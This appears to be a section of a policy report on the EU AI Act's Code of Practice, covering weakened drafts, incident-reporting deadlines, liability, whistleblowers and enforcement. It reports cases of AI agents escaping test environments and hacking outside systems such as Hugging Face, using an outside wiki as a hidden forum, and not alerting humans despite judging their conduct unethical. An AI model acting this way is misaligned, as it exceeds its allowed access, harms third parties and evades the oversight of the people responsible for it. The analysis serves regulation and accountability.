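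The third draft had 16 safety commitments and the final text has 10. Much of this was reorganisation. The annual check of the framework, for example, lost its own commitment and became part of the first one. Other changes altered what companies have to do, and several made the duties weaker:

- The safety section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required at least one tier at which the company would consider the risk unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. The final text requires only a tier that the model hasn't reached.
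- The draft allowed a lighter assessment for models derived directly from one that had already passed a full assessment. The drafters warned that a broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole". The final text dropped the need for direct derivation, and it also lets companies use models released before the Code as the safe reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.
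- The draft contained a promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the AI Office. In the final text, not retaliating is one of several examples of a healthy risk culture.

The security rules changed less than it seems. The draft required companies to meet at least the third level on a scale of security for AI models devised by RAND, an American research organisation. An older version of METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, based on that draft, includes the same minimum. The final text drops this minimum and lets each company set its own goal, but the goal must cover well-resourced criminals and insiders, much the same attackers as the draft covered. The final text loses more by narrowing what companies must protect. The draft also covered training code and "algorithmic insights", but the final appendix concentrates on the model's parameters, so it gives less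 protection against the algorithm theft that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan.

The final text is stricter than the third draft in other respects. It has a compulsory process for identifying risks to fundamental rights and society, which the draft listed only for "potential consideration". It also restores a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models, which the draft had dropped, but only for each company's most capable models.

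One of the draft's examples of an unacceptable tier was a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The drafters noted that the security such a model would need did not yet exist. Under the draft, a company would have had to define a tier like this in advance, but the final text lets it leave that judgement until a model gets close.

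### Industry's influence on the text

Developers had better access to the expert drafters than most participants did, including separate workshops. This is reasonable up to a point, since developers know what is technically possible, but critics thought it went much further. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The group and its partner LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages", as Euronews (2025) reported. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, so their conclusion isn't neutral.

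Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the same two groups were also taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to help draft the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

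According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, several members of the European Parliament made a similar charge in July 2025. They alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that cut public transparency and weakened the rules on assessing and mitigating risk. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes. Part of the cut to transparency came earlier, in the third draft, which limited publication to cases where it was necessary for dealing with the risks.

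Industry groups complained too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called the final text too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act, although it acknowledged that the safety measures had become simpler. Meta refused to sign. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, though complaints from both sides don't prove that the result was balanced.

The evidence that companies had special access is stronger than the evidence that their access caused any particular change. In their notes, the drafters attribute many of the earlier changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, but some of their reasons are good. For example, they removed numerical performance indicators, such as hours of engineering work, because a company could meet the number without doing the job well. The wider definition of similar models is harder to defend, because the drafters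 had warned about it themselves four months earlier.

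## When must a developer report that something went wrong?

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The provider must also report possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, inform national authorities. The Act gives these providers no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice gives its signatories 2 to 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm.

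In 2026 several AI models left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, apparently without killing or injuring anyone. Lawyers disagree about whether such break-ins are serious enough to report and whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

### What counts as a serious incident

The definition is in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

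- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. If a clinic's chatbot recommends the wrong dose and a patient dies, the company that made the underlying model may have to report the death, even though another firm built the chatbot.

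Other words make the definition narrow, or at least uncertain. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this. The Commission has drafted guidance on the same definition, but for a separate duty that covers high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), whether harm to property counts under the draft depends partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. By that standard, the loss of a database that its owner restores from a backup within an hour probably wouldn't count, while the permanent loss of a hospital's records might.

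The definition of a serious incident doesn't mention hacking, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission's non-binding guidelines for general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for serious breaches.

### The Code's deadlines

Commitment 9 of the Code sets these limits for the first report, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

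| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death or disruption is enough, so the company can't wait for proof. Companies have more time to report a death than a power cut, probably because the authorities need to act quickly when a failing power grid or a stolen model can do more damage every hour.

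Suppose Kestrel, the invented model from the earlier example, is now on sale to vetted security firms. A gang steals one firm's login and uses Kestrel to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies. The developer learns of Kestrel's involvement on 1 March. If the disruption is irreversible, the first report is due within two days, by 3 March. If the hospital can restore its network, the two-day limit may not apply, but the attack is still a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report is due by 6 March. If the death were the only harm, the report would be due by 11 March. The developer can't know on 1 March whether the hospital will be able to restore its network, so it would be safest to report within two days.

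After the first report, the developer sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. If Kestrel's developer first reports on 3 March, its updates are due by 31 March and 28 April. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so. It can add the root cause later, describing the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed.

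A company can only report what it has noticed and recorded. According to act legal, the Commission is concerned that evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company hears about an incident. Signatories therefore have to collect relevant information before anything goes wrong, and keep their documentation for at least five years. They must also look beyond their own records. If a model contributes to harm in a hospital, for example, the developer may see only the text going into and out of the model. The Future of Life Institute lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources companies must watch. Companies must also give downstream developers, users and others a clear way to report incidents to them.

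In late 2025 the institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. The companies may still have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents.

### What companies reported in 2026

In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the AI Office. Forbes Romania reported it on 22 July in Pană (2026), *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*.

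Days later, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*).

Two further incidents at OpenAI became public without a formal report to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, OpenAI's agents used an outside German-language wiki as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest.

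| Incident | Formal report to the AI Office | How the public learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, from OpenAI | OpenAI's disclosure in July | Bastians and Herbosch |
| Three outside organisations | Press coverage mentions none | Anthropic's disclosure on 31 July | McNeil |
| German-language wiki | None | Press reports | Euractiv |
| RubyGems | None by 18 September | Researchers' account of 11 September | Euractiv |

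Neither Euractiv nor Bastians and Herbosch gives the date of OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, so it isn't clear whether the company met the five-day deadline. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Voluntary documents are not the same as a serious-incident report, which has fixed contents and deadlines.

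A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company hadn't filed a formal report. If OpenAI first learned of the allegations from the researchers' account, a five-day deadline would have expired on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article, though it may have learned of them earlier. The deadline would have applied only if the event was a serious breach, and an unsuccessful search for a weakness may not be one. Euractiv's headline says that OpenAI failed to report as the rules require, but the article says the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

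### Whether a break-in is serious enough

Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face incident. They write that it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They cite Bastians and Herbosch in support, but Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable and warn that future incidents may not be.

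The answer depends partly on whether the company has signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, and Commitment 9 expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory that hid a break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face would struggle to cite the Code as evidence of compliance. The doubt matters more for a company that hasn't signed, which could reasonably argue that Article 3(49) lists four kinds of harm and that the Commission can't add a fifth through guidelines.

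Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading its duty narrowly, since it reported only what seems to be its most serious incident. That is possible, but a company that read the duty correctly might also report only that incident, because the definition covers only serious harm and using someone's website as a message board may not cause any. It would be more worrying if OpenAI had not reported an incident as serious as the one involving Hugging Face.

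### Models that are still under test

The models at OpenAI and Anthropic were being tested when they broke into other organisations' systems, so it is also disputed whether the Act covered them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A provider is a company that places a model on the market, meaning that it supplies the model for the first time. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Zhang Ying argues that these definitions together create a gap in which a company could have a dangerous model in its laboratory and no clear duty to report what the model does.

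Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act plainly doesn't cover testing. He told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping during tests.

The Commission disagrees, at least about escapes. One of its officials told Euronews anonymously that it won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

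The comparison explains why someone should regulate escapes, but it doesn't show that this law does. A better argument is that the duty to assess risks in Article 55(1)(b) covers "the development" of a model (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). It would be strange for the Act to require a company to assess the danger of an escape during development but not to report one. Still, "development" appears in the paragraph on assessing risks and not in the one on incidents, and both paragraphs apply only to providers of models that meet the Act's definition.

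The case for reporting is much stronger when the model under test is a new version of one already on sale. The Commission's guidelines count both as the same model, so the company can't easily claim that the model has never reached the market. But Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. If that model shared little with OpenAI's products, this argument doesn't help the Commission much.

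Andrš argues that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. Recital 97 supports this reading without proving it, since recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. The recital excludes a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial chatbot might therefore fall within the Act, and so might one that breaks into other people's accounts.

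Scannell's reading of the text is better for a model that was never on the market and that its developer used only for research. The Commission's interpretation would also be awkward in practice, because the company would have no enforceable duty to contain the model during the test and would have to report only after containment had failed. But Scannell's interpretation leaves a large gap, because developers test and use their most capable models internally before selling them. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes a similar incident at Google, whose Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Legislators could close the gap by extending the reporting duty to testing and internal use, as the research organisation GovAI proposes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

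### Near misses

Even if the Act covers testing, a company generally doesn't have to report a near miss, because a serious incident has to lead to harm. If Kestrel starts copying its parameters to an outside server and an engineer stops the transfer halfway, nobody has died and nothing has broken, so the developer probably doesn't have to report it under Article 55(1)(c).

Transport regulators treat such events very differently. The New Zealand Civil Aviation Authority's rules define a "serious incident" as one in which an accident nearly occurred. Two airliners passing within metres of each other would qualify, even if the passengers never noticed. Australian rail operators must report events that could have caused significant property damage, serious injury or death, according to the national rail safety regulator's *Reporting Requirements for Notifiable Occurrences* (ONRSR, 2019).

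The Code deals with near misses only indirectly. A signatory that reports a serious incident must include any patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, that it can reasonably connect to the incident. The AI Office therefore learns about these warning signs after the harm has happened. A severe enough near miss could also require a signatory to update its Model Report, but the signatory would be the first to judge whether it was severe enough.

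The Hugging Face incident may be an example of what this approach misses. According to Zhang, outside safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications between models during tests in May and had let the training run continue. If OpenAI had been required to report such observations, the AI Office could have asked about them two months before the break-in. But warnings are easier to recognize afterwards, and the Office might have received that report along with hundreds of others that led nowhere.

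The main practical objection to compulsory near-miss reporting is the number of reports it would produce. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 crosses a boundary it shouldn't cross, the company would send 10 reports a day, or 3,650 a year. Most would be trivial. In October, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that a model that couldn't load a practice version of a US government form had found the real one and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

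Following the rail rule could limit the number of near-miss reports. A developer would report a near miss only if it could have caused serious harm, which would cover Kestrel's half-finished transfer but probably not the visa forms. It could send the rest as statistics every few months. The developer would still have to judge what might have happened, and it would have some reason to underestimate the harm. GovAI recommends compulsory near-miss reports and independent investigations of the most serious cases. It also points out that the EU doesn't require developers to share lessons from incidents with each other, so a second company could repeat a mistake that the first had already explained to the AI Office.

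The number of incidents that companies don't report is unknown. Experts on the AI Office's scientific panel raised concerns in October that many may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where these affected the EU, Uuk reports. This suggests that the formal reports don't give it a full count.

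### Fear of blame

Companies may stay silent because they expect a report to get them into trouble. The Commission has tried to reassure them by stating that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal compares this to the EU's data-protection law, under which reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but wonders whether the principle will hold in practice. The Hugging Face incident won't reassure worried companies, because OpenAI reported it and still received formal questions from the AI Office and a lawsuit in California. However, the publicity would probably have led to both even if OpenAI had never filed a report.

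Australia's Department of Home Affairs has a "just culture" policy for transport security incidents. A company doesn't face enforcement action if it voluntarily reports an incident within 24 hours of learning about it. If the department asks, the company must also investigate and report the results within 21 days. GovAI recommends that AI regulators test similar protection for early and candid reports.

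Fear of blame plausibly discourages reporting, but the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence for this because they have other explanations. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. If that account is right, OpenAI delayed because it wanted to be certain first, and the Code already addresses this by accepting incomplete first reports. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's break-ins, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. That looks more like fear of bad publicity, which a promise of leniency from a regulator wouldn't remove.

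If protection from penalties covered every incident that a company reported promptly, a careless developer could damage a hospital's systems, report it the next day and avoid a fine. A narrower version would protect companies only when they report near misses, or would reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly without cancelling it. This would encourage companies to share information that the law doesn't yet require, while leaving them responsible for serious harm. Companies that don't report an incident also run the risk that outsiders may discover it, as they did with RubyGems.

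## Who answers for a model, and who checks the developer's claims?

The AI Act places its duties on companies, but individuals within them decide whether to delay a release or act on a warning. The Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. It also requires them, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators. If a model still causes harm, the Commission can fine the provider, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. They have to rely on other laws, which cover injuries to people much better than losses to businesses.

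### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The developer of Kestrel, the invented hacking model from the earlier examples, might assign them like this:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A risk committee of the board |
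| Ownership | Managing a model's risks and responding to serious incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Carrying out risk assessments and checking the owners' work | The chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit |

The Code presumes that an arrangement like this is adequate, although a company can choose another that suits its structure. Most importantly, the chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. A head of product who wants to launch Kestrel in March has a reason to find its risks acceptable, so someone with no stake in the launch has to check them. A small company can assign oversight to one board member, and support and monitoring to one executive.

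Commitment 8 doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto. If the officer thinks Kestrel needs another month of testing and the head of product disagrees, the Code lets the company decide whose view prevails. The board committee could settle the dispute, but only if it hears about it.

The Code also requires signatories to give these people "appropriate" resources: staff, money, information and computing power. It gives no figures. Safety tests may compete with training for the same chips, and a risk team that can't run its tests can do little to manage risk.

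The last part of Commitment 8 is a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are indicators, so a company could lack several of them and still argue that its culture is healthy.

Outsiders can hardly judge a company's culture until something goes wrong. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has tested Bonta's allegation, but a lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders can get the internal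 messages that could prove or disprove it.

### Independent evaluators

Internal auditors work for the company, so Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the model too. The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already found acceptable. Kestrel wouldn't qualify for cyber offence, because it is much better at hacking than its predecessor. It might qualify for biological risk, but only if its general abilities had also barely improved.

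The second exception applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company must start its search early, and the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. If the search succeeds, the evaluation may take another 20 business days, so the whole process could last about eight weeks.

A company that uses the second exception has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This allowance may not change the decision. Kestrel's developer had already doubled its estimate of how many attacks would get past its safeguards, which gave expected damage of €4 million a year. If it doubled the estimate again because no outsider had tested the model, expected damage would be €8 million, still below its limit of €10 million.

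Evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. In return, the company must give them the same kind of access and resources as its own testers, and it can't store or analyse their test inputs and the model's answers without permission. Otherwise it could train its next model on the test questions, which would make a good score much less informative.

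These rules protect the test better than they protect the evaluator's independence. The company chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice to the AI Office, but an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. A bad result doesn't block the release, because the company still makes that decision. For security, the Code requires an outside review only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company is the first to judge whether it is. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

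Outside investigators can learn a lot when a company gives them access. METR published an independent report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a legal complaint that cites METR for the findings that some agents' reasoning called their conduct "out of scope and unethical" and that no agent tried to alert a human. Investigators learned this only after the breach, whereas Appendix 3.5 is meant to produce such findings before a release. It is unclear how much the appendix would have helped, because the model involved was internal.

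### Whistleblowers

A company's employees may know about tests that it did not disclose to evaluators. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and prohibits dismissal, demotion and other retaliation. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports about breaches of the Act.

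The directive binds companies whether or not they have signed the Code, which treats non-retaliation only as one sign of a healthy culture. But the Code's wording is broader in one respect, because its example covers any information about systemic risks that a worker gives to the authorities, while the directive protects reports of breaches. If an engineer thinks that Kestrel's developer has set its damage limit far too high, that is certainly information about a systemic risk, but the engineer can't be sure that it is a breach, because Article 55 sets no limit.

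People who work with a provider can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and the European Commission promises to keep what they send confidential. Members of the public can use a separate Complaint Tool, but it is for AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot.

In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for a whistleblower channel that would allow anonymous communication and offer the same rights as national channels, including response deadlines and clear rules on going public and on trade secrets. The Commission's announcement of its whistleblower tool mentions security and confidentiality but none of these rights.

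Geography may be a bigger problem, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California for American employers. The AI Office can read a tip from an engineer in San Francisco, but a European directive is unlikely to get the engineer reinstated if they are fired for sending it. That engineer would depend mainly on American law, and California's SB 53 has its own whistleblower protections.

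### Representatives and downstream companies

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers requests from the AI Office. The Office can contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider.

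The representative must also resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. This makes the representative a modest check on the provider as well as a point of contact. But the provider chooses the representative and gives it most of its information, so it is most likely to resign when the problem is already obvious.

The Act divides responsibility between a model's provider and the companies that build on the model according to what each makes. When a clinic's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the model's provider answers for the model's documentation and, if the model is in the upper tier, its systemic risks. The company that built the chatbot answers for the product, including how it connects the model to patient records. If the clinic turned a general chatbot into a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, it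 could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

This division is sensible in principle, but the patient knows only that the dose was wrong. The model may have made a mistake, the chatbot may have fetched another patient's weight, or a nurse may have ignored a warning. Each company can blame the others, and the patient has none of the records. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses this difficulty and argues for new European rules on liability.

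### Compensation under EU law

Since 1985, EU law has let consumers claim compensation for damage from defective products, and legislators updated the rules in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless.

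The directive also covers makers of defective components, and a model built into a chatbot seems to count as a component. If the model was defective, the patient could claim full compensation from either the chatbot's maker or the model's provider, leaving the two companies to divide the cost between them. Neither company can use its terms of service to avoid a patient's claim.

Patients also get help proving their claims. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The evaluation records and incident reports required by the AI Act would be obvious documents to request.

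A company can be liable after the sale for faulty updates and missing security updates while it still controls the software, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). These rules come from a directive, which doesn't normally bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not yet sent the necessary bill to parliament five days before the deadline, so Austrian patients may have to wait for this protection.

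The directive leaves out many of the losses that AI is likely to cause. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not money that an AI agent simply loses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear its AI agent's losses, and the directive wouldn't change that. Only individuals, not companies, can claim. If a gang used Kestrel to shut down a hospital and a patient died, the family might have a claim, provided it could show that Kestrel was defective. The hospital couldn't claim under the directive for its ruined systems or lost income.

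The Hugging Face breach falls outside the directive for two reasons. The victim was a company, and a maker isn't liable for a product it never put on the market, which would probably protect OpenAI from liability for its internal research model.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have filled some of these gaps. It covered fault-based claims, which companies as well as people can bring, and which can cover more kinds of loss where national law allows. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants can still sue for negligence, but they have to prove it under national rules.

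The incidents of 2026 revived the argument over AI liability rules. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing the rules back.

### The lawsuits in America

The main lawsuits over the 2026 incidents are in California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first against OpenAI on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked, was taking no action.

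LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission. It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted on its own. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It argues that employees either knew or were wilfully blind, as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

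LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff diverted from other work to brief people about the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible. LASST is asking for a court order, rather than damages, forbidding OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents.

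California's own suit, which Bonta filed on 16 November, is a bigger threat to OpenAI. It alleges that the company made misleading claims about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, a subpoena revealed incidents that OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed.

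The state is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. The total would depend almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted one violation for every customer who read a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

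Public Citizen and three other non-profits had gone much further four days earlier. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, and asked a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

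- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The claim about hacking is the easiest to support, since hacking is already a crime. The claim about general intelligence is much harder to support because no California statute forbids developing it. The plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders on the danger, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These statements are embarrassing for the companies but don't show that they broke the law. The companies can also argue that California's legislature already chose in SB 53 to let them develop frontier models under certain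 conditions. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

Other suits concern ordinary users of ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June for deceptive practices, public nuisance and breach of its duty of care (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Eight more states sued in October, accusing the company of endangering children and misleading consumers and seeking penalties and damages (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The clearest examples of victims suing on their own behalf are seven product-liability cases that injured users and families brought against OpenAI in November 2025 (Batt and Dinçer's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025).

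### Compensation and catastrophe

Advocates of stronger liability rules argue that regulatory duties alone leave victims uncompensated. They are right about everyday and medium-sized harms. Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, and reporting an incident, however thoroughly, doesn't compensate a hospital for its repairs.

Liability would also change what companies do before any harm occurs. Without safeguards, Kestrel would cause an expected €80 million of extra damage a year, and its safeguards cut this to €4 million. If the safeguards cost €5 million, a developer that never pays for the damage saves money by leaving them out, while one that pays for all of it would spend €5 million to avoid €76 million in damages. Liability would therefore give the company a reason to set a sensible limit on risk, which the Code mostly leaves to the company's judgement. But the hospitals can't claim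 under the new directive, so in Europe this incentive depends on national negligence law.

The opposing argument is that liability comes too late for a catastrophe and deters too weakly, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth €50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of a disaster that would cost €1 trillion. The expected harm is €1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most €50 billion, so its expected loss is only €50 million a year. Even if every victim were certain to win in court, the company would have a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the danger justifies. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but no insurer could cover a trillion euros.

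A judge can sometimes order a company to stop before harm occurs. In September Florida filed a motion asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The motion was still pending in November, and it isn't clear that it caused the pause, since the summer's incidents had also given OpenAI reason to be cautious.

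Court orders are still a poor replacement for regulation. A judge sees only the disputes that somebody brings, has no team to test models, and may get contradictory requests. The non-profits want developers to stop, while another suit accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. For catastrophic risks, the case for duties before release is therefore much stronger than that for relying on lawsuits.

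Lawsuits can also make safety reports less candid. LASST took much of its account of the breach from the reports by OpenAI and METR, and a developer that expects opponents to quote its reports may write less in them. Under the Code, an incident report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant can still use the facts in it. Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying what each report must contain, so that a company can't protect itself by being vague.

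## How does the EU enforce these duties?

The European Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, require changes to it, take it off the market and fine the provider. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had used only the mildest, the information request, and had announced no formal proceedings or fines against a model provider.

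The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and entrusts the task to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A national authority checking a hiring tool can ask the Commission to look into the model inside it, but can't itself enforce that chapter against the model's provider. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with the EU's data-protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly. The drawback is that no other regulator can use these powers if the AI Office does nothing.

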